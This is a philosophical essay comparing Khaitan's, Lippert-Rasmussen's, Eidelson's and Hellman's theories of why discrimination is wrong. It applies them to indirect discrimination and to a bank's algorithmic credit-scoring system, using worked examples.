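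Khaitan gives one definition of the duty not to discriminate that covers direct discrimination, indirect discrimination, harassment and failure to make reasonable accommodation. A duty-bearer breaches it only if their conduct adversely affects someone and that effect is connected with membership of a protected group. The effect can be tangible, like losing a job, or expressive, like an insult. It need not be worse than what other people experience, so a manager who humiliates a female employee with sexual remarks harms her even if he treats the men just as badly.

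Expressive effects also help with a familiar puzzle about levelling down. Suppose a town must open its swimming pool to black residents and closes it instead. Nobody can now swim there, so black residents are no worse off than white ones in any tangible way. But closing a pool to avoid sharing it sends an insulting message, so the closure can still be discriminatory under a definition that includes expressive effects.

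Affirmative action falls outside this duty, because no individual has a right to it and an organisation can adopt it without having done anything wrong. *Affirmative Action in A Theory of Discrimination Law (2026)*, written for the book's tenth anniversary, reconsiders that part of Khaitan's framework in light of recent legal and theoretical debates.

Most people find it easy to say what the discriminator did to the victim in direct discrimination, but harder in indirect discrimination. A police force may set a minimum height, for example, without ever thinking about women. Khaitan holds that breaching the duty not to discriminate always harms someone and involves some wrongdoing, even without malice. In *Wrongs, group disadvantage, and the legitimacy of indirect discrimination law*, Khaitan and Steel (2018) develop this idea by distinguishing a general duty from a particular one. They place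 liability for indirect discrimination between affirmative action, which redistributes opportunities among groups, and negligence law, which makes one person compensate another for an injury.

Under British law, a claimant must show that a rule puts both her group and her personally at a particular disadvantage. A woman tall enough to meet a height minimum therefore has no claim against it. As under the European rule, the employer is not liable if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

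The particular duty differs from negligence in what the claimant must prove about causes. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that civil servants who failed a promotion test did not have to explain why ethnic minority and older candidates passed it less often than others. Khaitan and Steel defend departures from the usual requirement to prove causation by appealing to social realities and to the law's distributive side. Their case is easy to appreciate because the reasons for a gap in test results may lie in schools, neighbourhoods and earlier jobs, and few claimants could untangle them.

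Moreau notes that making indirect discriminators bear the costs can seem especially problematic, because the disadvantage also depends on other institutions, social conventions and sometimes the natural environment. Khaitan and Steel concede that liability is strict, so an employer can be liable without being at fault, but they argue that employers can avoid it to some degree and that it is in any case not unfair to them. Before adopting a height rule, for example, a police force can work out how many women it would exclude. So Khaitan and Steel think the wrong need not lie in the employer's attitude.

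A gap remains between the two levels of the theory. In *Discrimination Law and the Freedom to Live a Good Life* (2016), a review of the book, Moreau argued that Khaitan's account of how discriminators wrong particular people fits poorly with his account of what justifies the law. If the rules exist to narrow gaps between groups, a woman who sues may seem more like a useful enforcer than a victim. The analogy with contracts is of limited help, because breaking a promise is wrong even without contract law. A supporter of Khaitan needs to identify a wrong in indirect discrimination that likewise doesn't depend on the law.

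Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, argues that employers can wrong people by compounding an injustice they have already suffered. She revives this idea from a 1969 American case about a seniority system that effectively kept black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The victim therefore has a personal complaint, but it depends on history in a way that Khaitan's theory does not. If two groups were equally badly off, but only one because of past injustice, Hellman's argument would cover only that group.

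### Why only some people bear the duty

If relative group disadvantage is the problem, private choices are part of it. People who befriend and marry only within their own race can keep valuable contacts and wealth out of others' reach. Yet discrimination law does not regulate such choices, though it binds the state, employers, landlords and providers of goods and services.

Khaitan's first reason is that these actors are public enough in character that their claim to be free to discriminate is weak, whereas a person choosing a spouse has a strong one. The second is that they have the most control over who gets access to the basic goods. A landlord, for example, can shut a family out of a neighbourhood, which one unfriendly neighbour usually cannot do. Because these reasons concern power over opportunities rather than guilt, they fit a law that holds employers liable for rules they adopted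 without ill will. They also suggest that the list could grow if other organisations gained comparable power.

### Must the law judge what is valuable?

Khaitan's basic goods include valuable opportunities, meaning opportunities that are worth having, not just ones that people want. Philosophers call such a view perfectionist, but his version is permissive. It allows for many incompatible ways of living well, and a life can succeed without being devoted to any single ideal. Moreau accepts that his view is permissive, but objects that discrimination law doesn't work in a perfectionist way.

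Courts that protect religion ask whether a person's faith is a fundamental choice, not whether it is a good one. Many religions restrict what their members may do and believe. A perfectionist would have to count these restrictions as harmful, but the law protects the members anyway. Courts also don't judge the value of what the claimant wanted access to. A sweet shop may not turn customers away because of their race, even though, as Moreau points out, admission mostly gives them the chance to damage their teeth. A nightclub with degrading strip shows may not turn them away for that reason either.

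Khaitan can use the distinction between purpose and duty to give a good answer about the sweet shop. A general ban on excluding people from shops can widen everyone's range of valuable options without a judge checking what each shop sells, just as a speed limit can save lives without a judge asking whether a particular driver endangered anyone. Being turned away because of one's race can also damage self-respect, whatever the shop sells.

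The answer works less well for religion, because Khaitan says moral assessment belongs at the level where we decide which grounds to protect. He could say that freedom to choose a religion is valuable even when the religion chosen is not. But then the value lies in the choice itself, which moves him towards Moreau's view that the choice need only be fundamental to the person.

Moreau also worries that asking officials whether a group's way of life is valuable puts them in judgement over people whom others have long misunderstood and spoken for. She imagines Khaitan replying that this is a problem of institutional design, and that keeping the question out of court would solve it. She suspects that the problem is more than institutional, and that people perhaps cannot treat others as equals while measuring their values against an objective standard.

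Some moral judgement seems unavoidable, however. Moreau's own proposal, that the protected grounds are traits whose burdens people should not have to bear, requires a legislature to decide which traits those are. But deciding who should bear the burdens of a difference is less insulting to the person judged than deciding whether their different life is worth living.

O'Cinneide (2016), in *Justifying Discrimination Law*, finds the liberal case strong and the book invaluable, but thinks parts of the analysis miss the full complexity of discrimination law and the moral concerns behind it. The omission of poverty and the protection of men both suggest that any single purpose will fit some rules better than others. But much of Khaitan's theory does not depend on its perfectionism. Someone could replace valuable opportunities with opportunities that people have reason to want, and still hold that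 the law exists to reduce lasting gaps between groups.

### What one would need to know about a predictive system

Khaitan developed this theory for the conduct of employers, landlords and public authorities, so applying it to predictive systems is an inference. Still, the theory indicates what evidence would matter, and the usual tables of errors omit much of that evidence.

The bank wrongly refused 20% of the people in group A who would have repaid, and 5% of those in group B. Those figures alone would not show that it had discriminated unlawfully or worked against the law's purpose. If group A consisted of people born in the first half of the year, the gap would be strange and perhaps unfair, but like the firing of the Sagittarius, it would not be a matter for discrimination law. If A were a racial group with less wealth, worse housing and less political power than B, the same gap would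 bear directly on the law's purpose. Someone applying the theory therefore needs to know who the groups are and how they fare outside the data set.

An auditor next needs to establish what the bank does with the scores, because the duty concerns conduct that affects people, and a score has no effect on an applicant until somebody acts on it. If the bank refuses everyone above the cut-off, they lose something. If it instead offers them a smaller loan or free advice on their debts, they may lose much less or nothing. The auditor cannot tell which of these the bank does from the model's predictions alone.

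The harm a refusal does also depends on the rest of the market. An applicant whom one lender rejects can often try another. But if every lender in the region buys its scores from the same company, one mistaken score can shut her out of home ownership. That company lends no money and may never deal with her, so it isn't clearly an employer, landlord or service provider. Khaitan's point about control over access to basic goods would still support placing a duty on it.

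To justify using the system under the British rule, the bank would have to show that it was a proportionate way of limiting losses. Its case would be weaker if a less harmful system of similar accuracy were available. The bank could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody understood why the system scored group A higher, since *Essop* allows claimants to succeed without that explanation.

Judging the system against the purpose of the law would mean following the groups for years to see whether the lending policy widened or narrowed the gap between them. More approvals for group A would not necessarily narrow it, because borrowers who default can lose their homes and their access to credit. A loan counted as a false negative in the bank's table may therefore leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have.

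## What makes discrimination wrong according to Lippert-Rasmussen?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who teaches political theory at Aarhus University in Denmark, defends a harm-based account of wrongful discrimination in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013). If a bank refused someone a loan, he would first ask whether the refusal left her, or anyone else, worse off. The refusal may have helped her if she could never have repaid the loan. Someone who follows Khaitan would ask what such refusals do to the gap between her group and others. Hellman's review of the book (2014) called Lippert-Rasmussen's argument for his account "provocative". His theory is a moral one, so critics test it against particular cases and not against the law, and they have spent a decade inventing cases that it seems to get wrong.

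### A definition meant to raise suspicion

The generic definition of discrimination covers the airline that dismisses a pilot for poor eyesight, so meeting it is hardly grounds for an accusation. A definition on which discrimination is always wrong has the opposite fault, because nobody could then sensibly ask whether all discrimination is unjust. In *Private Discrimination* (2006), Lippert-Rasmussen looks for a sense between these two. There, X discriminates against Y if:

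1. X treats Y differently from Z, or from how X would treat Z;
2. the difference disadvantages Y, or X believes that it does;
3. what "suitably" explains the difference is that Y and Z belong, or that X believes they belong, to different socially salient groups.

A hypothetical case shows what "suitably" rules out. In it, all men die by the age of seventy, while all women live to at least 1,000. When doctors cannot treat everyone, they save the patient who has had fewer years of life, so they always choose a man over a woman. This practice disadvantages women, but it is not sex discrimination, because the doctors attach no importance to sex in itself and would also choose the younger of two men. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it would be sex discrimination if people believed in allocating treatment this way only because men hold power over women.

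In the 2013 book, Lippert-Rasmussen calls the narrower kind "group discrimination". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the act must belong to a widespread pattern of such acts, and must be harmful or disrespectful because it does. A landlord who turns away tenants of a certain religion, for example, adds to the refusals they also meet from employers and shopkeepers, while one who turns away people with green eyes adds to no such pattern. Lippert-Rasmussen includes this condition because people use the word "discrimination" as an accusation, though one that the accused can sometimes answer. An act that meets his definition is therefore probably wrong, but not by definition.

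Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a group's salience does not in itself make an act worse. He compares discrimination against Danish citizens of Arab descent with otherwise similar treatment of people who have an ancestor from Inverness, and finds it hard to see how salience alone could matter. Discrimination against salient groups usually brings more harm and hatred, and those are what a moral theory has to assess. His definition identifies which acts are suspect, and his account of harm is meant to explain which of them are wrong.

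### Worse off than what?

On the harm-based account, wrongful discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been in some "suitable alternative situation" without it. This comparison differs from the one in the definition of discrimination. To tell whether an employer discriminates against a woman, one compares her treatment with a man's, whereas to tell whether he harms her, one compares her life with the life she would otherwise have had. *What Makes Discrimination Morally Wrong?* (Ishida, 2021) defends a similar distinction. It allows for discrimination without harm, as when a private charity gives most of its money to middle-aged white Protestant men. The charity treats others less well, but it may leave nobody worse off than if it had given nothing.

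On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, discrimination can be wrong because it harms someone other than its target. He imagines an ethnic majority that discriminates against one minority but harms only a different one. He doubts that anyone would be relieved to learn this. It is still strange to say that an act is wrong as discrimination because it harms someone the discriminator never had in mind.

The phrase "suitable alternative situation" also needs defining. In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr (2016) discuss a case from the book. In the 1930s, the head of a German university passes over a lecturer for promotion because he is Jewish. The lecturer emigrates to the United States and ends up far better off than if he had stayed. If we simply compare his life with the one he would have led if promoted, the head has not harmed him.

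Lippert-Rasmussen considers two other baselines. One is how the lecturer would have fared if the head had promoted him and nobody had discriminated afterwards. The other, which Lippert-Rasmussen calls the ideal baseline, is how the lecturer would have fared if everyone else had acted permissibly in every way from then on. Suppose the lecturer's life in America contains 70 units of welfare. With invented figures for the alternatives, the three baselines compare as follows.

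| Baseline | Lecturer's welfare in the alternative | Effect of the head's act |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the promotion and other people persecute him | 10 | Gain of 60 |
| He gets the promotion and nobody discriminates afterwards | 75 | Loss of 5 |
| He gets the promotion and everyone else acts permissibly | 80 | Loss of 10 |

The two revised baselines give the expected verdict here, but they would not if he had ended up with 90 units in America. They also compare the head's act with a world the head could not have brought about. Other persecutors caused much of the gap between 10 and 75, and it isn't obvious why a measure of what the head did should assume their absence.

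Another option is to look at one aspect of the lecturer's life instead of the whole. Losing the promotion is a local harm, even though he gains overall. But every act of discrimination involves some disadvantage, so if any local harm were enough, every act of discrimination would be wrong in one respect by definition. That would defeat the purpose of a neutral definition. Ishida avoids the problem by counting only overall harm. One could instead count only certain local harms, such as humiliation, but then whether the lecturer's treatment was wrong would depend on how he felt about it.

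### Priority and desert

On this account, some harms count more than others. Lippert-Rasmussen adopts a principle that the philosopher Richard Arneson proposed in another context, that people should act to produce the most moral value. A benefit has more moral value the larger it is, the worse off the person who receives it, and the more that person deserves it. Giving extra weight to benefits for the badly off is called prioritarianism, and taking desert into account as well makes the view "desert-prioritarianism". Ferracioli notes in a review of *Born Free and Equal?* that the book uses this view to explain why some forms of discrimination are prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless there is reason to conclude otherwise.

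Lippert-Rasmussen does not give exact weights, but a simple function shows how priority works. Desert aside, suppose that the moral value of a person's life is the square root of their welfare, and that two people each lose 9 units of welfare.

| Welfare before | Welfare after | Moral value before | Moral value after | Loss of moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 10 | 9.54 | 0.46 |

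The same loss counts more than twice as much for the person at 25. The person at 100 would have to lose 19 units before the loss counted as 1.0.

Now suppose a job is worth 9 units to whoever holds it. If a racist employer denies it to the person at 25 and gives it to the person at 100, the first person's loss lowers moral value by 1.0 and the second person's gain raises it by 0.44, a net loss of 0.56. If an affirmative action scheme moves the job the other way, the worse-off person's gain adds 0.83 and the better-off person's loss subtracts 0.46, a net gain of 0.37. Total welfare is the same either way, so a utilitarian, who only adds up welfare, would see no difference. The harm-based account can therefore explain why ordinary discrimination and affirmative action differ morally, although both select people by group membership. The job may also add more to the welfare of someone who has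 less money, which widens the difference.

This priority goes to individuals, not groups. If a poor man loses a job to a woman from a rich family, Lippert-Rasmussen gives his loss more weight than her gain, even though the average gap between men and women narrows. He so avoids the objection about group averages that Khaitan has to answer. Like Khaitan, he attaches no value to equality in itself, so he sees nothing good in making the better-off worse off for no one's benefit. But he sets no level at which people have enough. On his view, the wealthy woman whom an investment bank refuses to promote has a complaint simply because she loses something, though her loss carries less weight than a cleaner's would.

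Lippert-Rasmussen uses desert to answer a different objection, that an account based on total harm gives the victim's losses the same weight as anyone else's. He assumes that people who discriminate wrongly become less deserving. Suppose the discriminator and his victim are both at 25 units, and his losses are discounted by one fifth because he is less deserving. A loss of 9 units is then weighted by 0.8 for him and 1.0 for her. Suffering discrimination does not in itself make her more deserving. This account threatens to be circular, since what people deserve depends on whether they acted rightly, and what is right depends partly on what people deserve. One way to avoid the circularity is to let desert depend only on past conduct.

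A principle that maximises moral value can require discrimination. Suppose that men were worse off than women, and that a law excluding women from certain jobs would benefit men greatly and harm women only slightly. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that such a law could be permissible. He argues that rejecting this verdict would require an absolute ban on discrimination, and that absolute bans are implausible. His argument leaves out an intermediate view, on which there is a strong reason against excluding people by sex that only very large benefits can outweigh. This view would rule out many exclusions that his principle permits, without being absolute.

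### What is special about these harms?

If discrimination is wrong because it is harmful, it might seem to be wrong in the same way as theft or careless driving. Matt Cavanagh, a critic of egalitarian theories, objects that harm-based accounts miss what is distinctive about discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that discrimination can be a distinctive wrong without resting on a distinctive moral principle, because the harms it causes can be distinctive. Stigma, for example, affects others in the stigmatized group, while pain affects only the person who feels it and those who care about her. When an employer treats a black applicant as tainted because he is black, other black people suffer too, since some people will see them in the same way.

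These harms also accumulate. If a family applies for ten flats and nine landlords refuse because of its ethnicity, it loses time, but if the tenth also refuses, it has nowhere to live. Lippert-Rasmussen expects harm to rise steeply once the refusals against one person pass some threshold. People with green eyes, who are not a socially salient group, are unlikely to be refused that often. This explains why a society needs a word for disadvantage by socially salient group, even if salience has no moral weight of its own.

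### Why not look to the discriminator's beliefs?

Many people would say that the employer wrongs the black applicant by thinking him inferior. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander developed this idea in 1992, arguing that bias is intrinsically wrong when it reflects a false judgment that some people have less moral worth than others. In 2006, Lippert-Rasmussen tested this view with a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Suppose that animals have the same moral status as humans, and that two scientists perform equally painful experiments on them. One scientist falsely believes that animals have lower status, while the other knows that they are our equals.

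If false beliefs about status made the treatment disrespectful, the first scientist's experiments should be more disrespectful than the second's, but they don't seem to be. If either scientist is worse, it is the second, who knows the subjects' status. The harm is the same in both laboratories, so on a harm-based account the acts are equally wrong, and any difference lies in how we judge the scientists.

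Lippert-Rasmussen adds that a theory based on false judgments of worth has trouble with people who undervalue their own group. A woman in an oppressive society may favour men because she has come to believe that they are worth more. Her judgment is as false as that of a man who favours men for the same reason, so on this theory her bias would have to be equally wrong. Appealing to irrational beliefs about worth does not help much either, because a biased employer may have no view about anyone's moral status and just like some faces more than others.

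The cases of the two scientists are strong evidence against explaining the wrong by false belief, but not against every theory of disrespect. For Eidelson, disrespect is a failure to give someone's interests their proper weight when deciding what to do. Both scientists fail in that way, and he can add that the one who knows better is contemptuous. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the two cases are still a problem for Eidelson's theory. The theory can at least allow that the scientist who knows better is worse, whereas Alexander's implies that the other one is.

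Theories of disrespect usually assume that all people have equal moral status. In *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status* (2023), Lippert-Rasmussen notes that Peter Singer and others have given strong reasons to doubt this. If people were not moral equals, failing to treat them as equals could not be what makes discrimination wrong. The article proposes two other accounts of the wrong that don't depend on this assumption, rather than relying on harm alone.

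### Discrimination that harms nobody

A harm-based account can explain the case of the German lecturer more easily than it first appears. The head had every reason to expect that his refusal would harm the lecturer, so it was wrong on the evidence he had, whatever happened later. The refusal also added to a persecution that was ruining other people's lives. Either reply is sufficient, but both depend on details that Slavny and Parr remove from the case.

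Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, dislikes being near students with dark skin. She has read *Born Free and Equal?* and does not want to harm anyone, so she rejects these applicants only after arranging extra places for them at Oxford. The applicants don't mind which university they attend, and nobody else loses a place. Helen hides what she is doing so well that people think she champions racial equality. She still seems to act wrongly, even though she neither foresees nor causes harm, adds nothing to a racist culture, and there are no later wrongs for a revised baseline to remove.

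One might reply that losing a place at Cambridge is a local harm for which a place at Oxford compensates. To avoid this reply, a second version has Helen leave the Cambridge applications alone and only give these applicants the option of Oxford. In a third version, the applicants prefer Oxford, so she benefits them. Slavny and Parr also describe a man who votes against a job applicant because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

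Some of their other examples are weaker. In one, a racist millionaire gives money to people whose names he draws from the phone book, discarding any name he dislikes. Slavny and Parr think he harms nobody, but the people whose names he discards would otherwise have received the money, so they are worse off by the comparison in Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. In another, a teacher hands out unjustified detentions but spares ethnic minorities because she wants to avoid their company. The pupils in detention are plainly harmed. Defenders of a harm-based account have to answer the cases of the voter and the later versions of Helen.

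Lippert-Rasmussen holds that a harmless discriminator may have a bad character without acting wrongly. Since most discrimination does harm, people ought to develop a character averse to it, and we can criticise Helen for lacking one. Slavny and Parr object that this commits him to the general claim that motives never make an act impermissible, which they think has unattractive results elsewhere. Suppose robbers threaten to kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, and she does so only because she enjoys crime. The general claim implies that her robbery is permissible. This is less absurd than they suggest, because one can say that she did what she was entitled to do and revealed something awful about herself, which is close to what Lippert-Rasmussen says about Helen.

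The encyclopedia reports three further replies about a similar case, in which a sexist employer fires a woman who soon finds a better job and never learns his real reason.

- *Ishida* argues that the employer frustrates the woman's reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination. But a preference for a window seat doesn't make it wrong to take one, so much depends on why this preference is reasonable. If the answer is that discrimination harms her, the argument goes in a circle. If the answer is something else, that other factor explains the wrong.
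- *Berndt Rasmussen* suggests that being the object of a hostile attitude is itself a harm, though not a harm to welfare. Slavny and Parr complain that broadening "harm" in this way deals with rival theories "simply by colonising them". They are right that little would then separate the harm-based account from an account based on disrespect.
- *Arneson* proposes judging rules instead of single acts. Discrimination is usually harmful, and people who try to pick out the harmless cases will often be mistaken or dishonest, so we do better to teach a rule that forbids it altogether. The employer breaks that rule.

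Arneson's reply is the most useful of the three, because it condemns harmless discrimination for a reason that still rests on preventing harm. But it changes Lippert-Rasmussen's theory, which evaluates acts and sets of acts, by allowing an act to be wrong even if it does more good than any alternative. It also does little to explain what complaint the applicants would have if they found out what Helen had done, since they would hardly object that she had broken a rule with good average results. Lippert-Rasmussen's reply keeps his account intact, and it succeeds for those who can accept that Helen does nothing wrong. For anyone who cannot, none of the three replies explains her wrong in terms of harm to welfare.

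Slavny and Parr also object that even when discrimination is harmful, the harm does not fully explain why it is wrong. Suppose that Helen rejects the applicants and they get no place at Oxford. Her conduct is now worse, but it still has the feature that made it wrong in the original, harmless case. They also conjecture that many people would condemn her on hearing that her act "may be either harmful or harmless", before learning which. This second point proves little, because an act that may be harmful is risky, and risk is enough to condemn drunk driving before anyone knows whether it caused harm. The first point is only as strong as the judgment that Helen acts wrongly in the original case.

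In *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, Bengtson describes a gunman who wants to kill someone, sees a black person and a white person, and shoots the black person because he thinks black people are inferior. The victim dies instantly and painlessly. Philosophers have long argued about how death can be bad for someone who no longer exists, and the usual answer is that it deprives her of the good life she would have had. Bengtson replies that the killing would still be wrongful discrimination even if a truck had been about to kill the victim anyway.

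The truck case is a problem for nearly every theory of harm, so it is not a special objection to Lippert-Rasmussen's. Bengtson's comparison with a coin toss is more troubling. If the gunman had chosen his victim by tossing a coin, someone would still have died, but choosing by race seems to add a further wrong. Defenders of a harm-based account could attribute this further wrong to the fear that racist killings cause, or to the victim's position in an unequal society. But Bengtson stipulates that nobody will ever know about the killing, and notes that a lone racist could do the same in a society without racial inequality.

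The same difficulty arises in ordinary hiring. If two applicants are equally able, well off and deserving, an employer who picks between them out of prejudice produces as much moral value as one who tosses a coin. Lippert-Rasmussen comes close to saying this when he observes that, without the discrimination, the successful applicant would have missed out instead. He holds that the distinctive harm of discrimination tends to arise only in societies where discrimination is already widespread.

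### Acts too small to change a pattern

In such a society, the harm-based account faces a different problem. An employer who refuses one more woman may make no noticeable difference to women's position, and no single employer could have closed the pay gap between men and women. If every employer can truthfully say this, the account seems to excuse them all. The case of the family looking for a flat is different because any one of the ten landlords who refused them could have given them a home, so each refusal made a large difference.

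Lippert-Rasmussen solves this by applying his principle to sets of acts as well as single acts. Together, the refusals do great harm, and a different set of decisions would have produced more moral value. Arneson (2006) similarly suggests in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* that a person acts wrongly by helping to maintain a vicious hierarchy instead of opposing it. A refusal can also encourage other employers to do the same, which makes its effects larger than they look.

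But a set of acts can be wrong without each act in it being wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen makes this point himself against Moreau in *Moreau on Discrimination* (2020), observing that one can think global warming is morally objectionable without thinking that his flight to a workshop in Toronto wronged anybody. He also asks about a blatantly unjust act in the last days of apartheid that helps to discredit the system. Both he and Moreau have to say whether such an act is wrong even though it weakens the pattern it belongs to. On Lippert-Rasmussen's own principle, the act isn't wrong if it does enough good.

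Some critics go further and argue that only a society's major institutions, not individuals, are responsible for unjust patterns. The state would then have to deal with the pay gap, but the employer would not be entirely excused, because the woman he turned away still missed out on a job. If she was worse off than the man who got it, the refusal is wrong on the harm-based account even without considering the pattern. The pattern is needed mainly to explain why the refusal is so much worse than an unfair decision based on star signs.

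### How far the 2025 book changes the view

In *Wrongful Discrimination* (Cambridge University Press, November 2025), Lippert-Rasmussen is more pessimistic. His verdict on single-factor accounts, including harm-based ones, is "bleak" because they all struggle with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms.

Someone could accept everything in Lippert-Rasmussen's 2013 book, *Born Free and Equal?*, and still agree with his 2020 essay that single-factor accounts have poor prospects. *Born Free and Equal?* argued that harm explains the wrong of discrimination better than the discriminator's mental states or the objective meaning of the act, but it did not claim that harm explains everything. In a note to the 2020 essay, Lippert-Rasmussen quotes his earlier concession that harm-based accounts "may not offer a satisfactory, complete account" and that fairness may play a role too. He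 also denies that his theory was ever clearly a single-factor one, since welfare, priority and desert each matter and none reduces to the others.

In 2013 Lippert-Rasmussen defended the harm-based account against its rivals, while allowing that other factors might supplement it. By 2025 he groups it with those rivals and finds that they all fall short on the same three kinds of case. The later book also stresses that group discrimination often wrongs the people subjected to it, and that this bears on whether the act is permissible. A principle about producing the most moral value has no obvious place for that idea, because it ranks outcomes regardless of who has a complaint against whom. The case of Helen's applicants raises the same issue.

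Surprisingly, the harm-based account handles indirect discrimination and algorithms less well than standard cases, even though a height rule or a hiring model can leave people worse off without anyone having a hostile thought. One likely reason, inferred from his earlier work, is that every selection rule disappoints someone, and harm alone does not distinguish the disappointments that are wrongful discrimination from the rest. It is also harder to choose a baseline for measuring harm. A lender that replaces its loan officers with a predictive system may leave an applicant worse off than a more accurate system would, yet better off than the officers did. Whether the lender has harmed her depends on which of these alternatives is the right comparison, and the three baselines for the German lecturer do not settle that.

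## Can an algorithm disrespect, demean or subordinate anyone?

The main rivals to the harm-based account focus on how a decision-maker regards people, what a decision expresses about them, or what standing it leaves them with, so they do not depend on a baseline for measuring harm. In his 2025 book, Lippert-Rasmussen finds that accounts based on disrespect and social equality, like those based on harm, fit algorithms less well than they fit ordinary direct discrimination.

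Suppose the bank in the earlier tables bought its model from a software company. The company's engineers trained the model on records of past repayments, without using anyone's ethnicity, and neither they nor the bank's managers wish anyone ill. Group A is a poor ethnic minority. The bank refuses half of the applicants from Group A and a fifth of those from the majority. The philosophers below did not write about this bank, so the verdicts on it are inferences from their views.

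### Whose deliberation counts?

In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is intrinsically wrong because it manifests disrespect for people as persons. To respect someone as an equal, a decision-maker has to value her interests as much as other people's, unless there is a good reason to discount them, and make some effort to find out what they are. Disrespect therefore doesn't require hostility or a belief that she is inferior. A manager can disrespect her by never thinking about her at all, so the bank's lack of ill will does not rule out disrespect.

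The model itself does not deliberate. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, concludes that theories about a decision-maker's mental state do not carry over naturally to algorithms. If those theories are right, a system could be morally objectionable without being an example of wrongful discrimination. But Binns allows for exceptions, such as when engineers build in a bias on purpose or negligently ignore unequal results. The training data may also consist of earlier human judgements. If prejudice shaped those judgements, we might criticise the model much as we criticise a committee's collective judgement.

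That last exception does not cover this bank, because its model learned from repayments rather than loan officers' opinions. Even where the exception applies, the prejudiced officers never considered today's applicants, so the disrespect would have to come from whoever copied the officers' judgements without checking them.

The bank's managers do deliberate, for instance when they choose a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £2,000 and a default costs it £6,000. If an applicant's risk of default is p, lending to her is profitable when 2,000(1 − p) exceeds 6,000p, so when the risk is below 25%. Suppose also that a repaid loan is worth £2,000 to the borrower, and ignore what a default costs her. Managers who counted this benefit as fully as the bank's own money would lend whenever 4,000(1 − p) exceeded 6,000p, up to a risk of 40%. Counting it only for majority applicants would be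 disrespect in Eidelson's sense, and it would show in the cut-offs, which would be 40% for the majority and 25% for the minority.

A bank that uses 25% for everyone gives no weight to any applicant's interests. Whether this disrespects the minority depends on how one states the disrespect theory. In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen works out what he considers the theory's most attractive version before rejecting it. On that version, discrimination is disrespectful if the decision-maker discounts the victims' interests more steeply than other people's, relative to the weight those interests really have. The bank may be callous, but it does not disrespect the minority in particular, because it discounts everyone's interests completely.

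The managers could still slight the minority at another stage. Suppose they test the model's accuracy only on majority applicants because they don't think the others are worth the expense. They then take more care over the majority's interests than the minority's. Eidelson's definition of discrimination excludes rules that have unequal effects but involve no representation of the trait. This excludes the model, which makes no reference to ethnicity, but not the decision about testing, which does refer to it.

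Critics object that disrespect is a feature of the managers and not of what they did. Two banks might use the same model and refuse the same people. The first bank's managers studied the refusals and gave everyone's interests fair weight, while the second bank's managers never considered the minority. Only the second bank's managers are disrespectful, yet its applicants fare no worse. Thomsen argues that differences in blame can explain our reactions to such cases. Someone who reasons responsibly to a false belief about other people's moral status is merely unfortunate. Someone who reasons carelessly, or forgets to consider them, deserves some blame, and someone who knows that they are equals but discounts their interests anyway deserves the most.

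One reply, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that discrimination is an exception to the general rule that motives affect blame but not permissibility. For example, an employer with wide discretion to dismiss staff still may not dismiss a woman for being a woman. In a recent version of this reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak argue that bad attitudes make discrimination against marginalised groups wrong because those attitudes are part of what gives the groups a lower standing. This could apply to the second bank's managers if indifference counts as a bad attitude.

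A comparison with juries supports Eidelson more directly. If jurors convict a defendant by tossing a coin, he has a complaint about how they decided, even if he is guilty and a careful jury would also have convicted him. Minority applicants at the second bank have a similar complaint, which isn't only about the managers' characters.

It is harder to say how much weight the managers should give applicants' interests, such as whether they should give up £10 of profit, or £1,000, to spare a reliable borrower a refusal. Thomsen quotes Lippert-Rasmussen's suspicion that respect is "parasitic" on a prior account of what morality requires. The cut-off example partly supports this suspicion. Unequal weights are easy to recognise as disrespectful, but the managers can't use the idea of respect to decide whether 25% or 40% is the right cut-off for everyone.

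Eidelson thinks that people also deserve respect for their autonomy, which includes paying attention to the choices they have made in shaping their lives. Some philosophers consider this the most promising basis for a theory of algorithmic discrimination, because models can disadvantage groups that nobody has heard of. For example, an employer might deny promotion to people whom a model classes as prone to depression, most of whom would not know they were in that group. The group has no social identity to stigmatise or history of subordination, but its members still seem to have a complaint.

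On this view, a generalisation becomes wrongful discrimination when someone uses it to disadvantage people without adequate justification. An age limit for airline pilots is justified because passengers' lives depend on it, whereas denying someone a job over a predicted illness usually isn't. The view's defenders conclude that a human being should make any decision that seriously affects people's rights, or at least be able to explain and revise it. They concede that opacity alone doesn't make a system discriminatory if everyone is equally subject to it. But without an explanation, nobody can check whether the system relied on an objectionable ground.

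The demand for justification is reasonable, but requiring a person to approve each decision does not guarantee respect. A clerk who confirms each of the bank's refusals in three seconds has not deliberated about any of them. The view also departs from Eidelson's starting point, because whether a generalisation is adequately justified depends on the interests at stake and not only on how anyone weighed them.

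### Can a hidden score demean anyone?

Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that social context determines whether it does. In one of her examples, taken from Nelson Mandela's autobiography, South African prisons under apartheid made prisoners classified as black wear shorts, while other prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but in a country influenced by British custom they were clothes for boys. The rule was demeaning whether or not it made anyone worse off.

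On Hellman's view, unequal treatment can be wrong even if the people affected don't feel demeaned and nobody intended it. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, thinks this makes the view particularly well suited to algorithms. People often can't tell that a system has treated them differently, and unequal treatment can emerge from harmless-looking data without any engineer intending it.

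A demeaning meaning can exist without anyone noticing it, but an algorithm's output may not have one. The prison shorts could demean because people already associated shorts with children. No such convention attaches to a risk score of 83% calculated from hundreds of details about someone's spending. It is puzzling how a pattern in a large data set could, by itself, express a judgement about anyone's worth.

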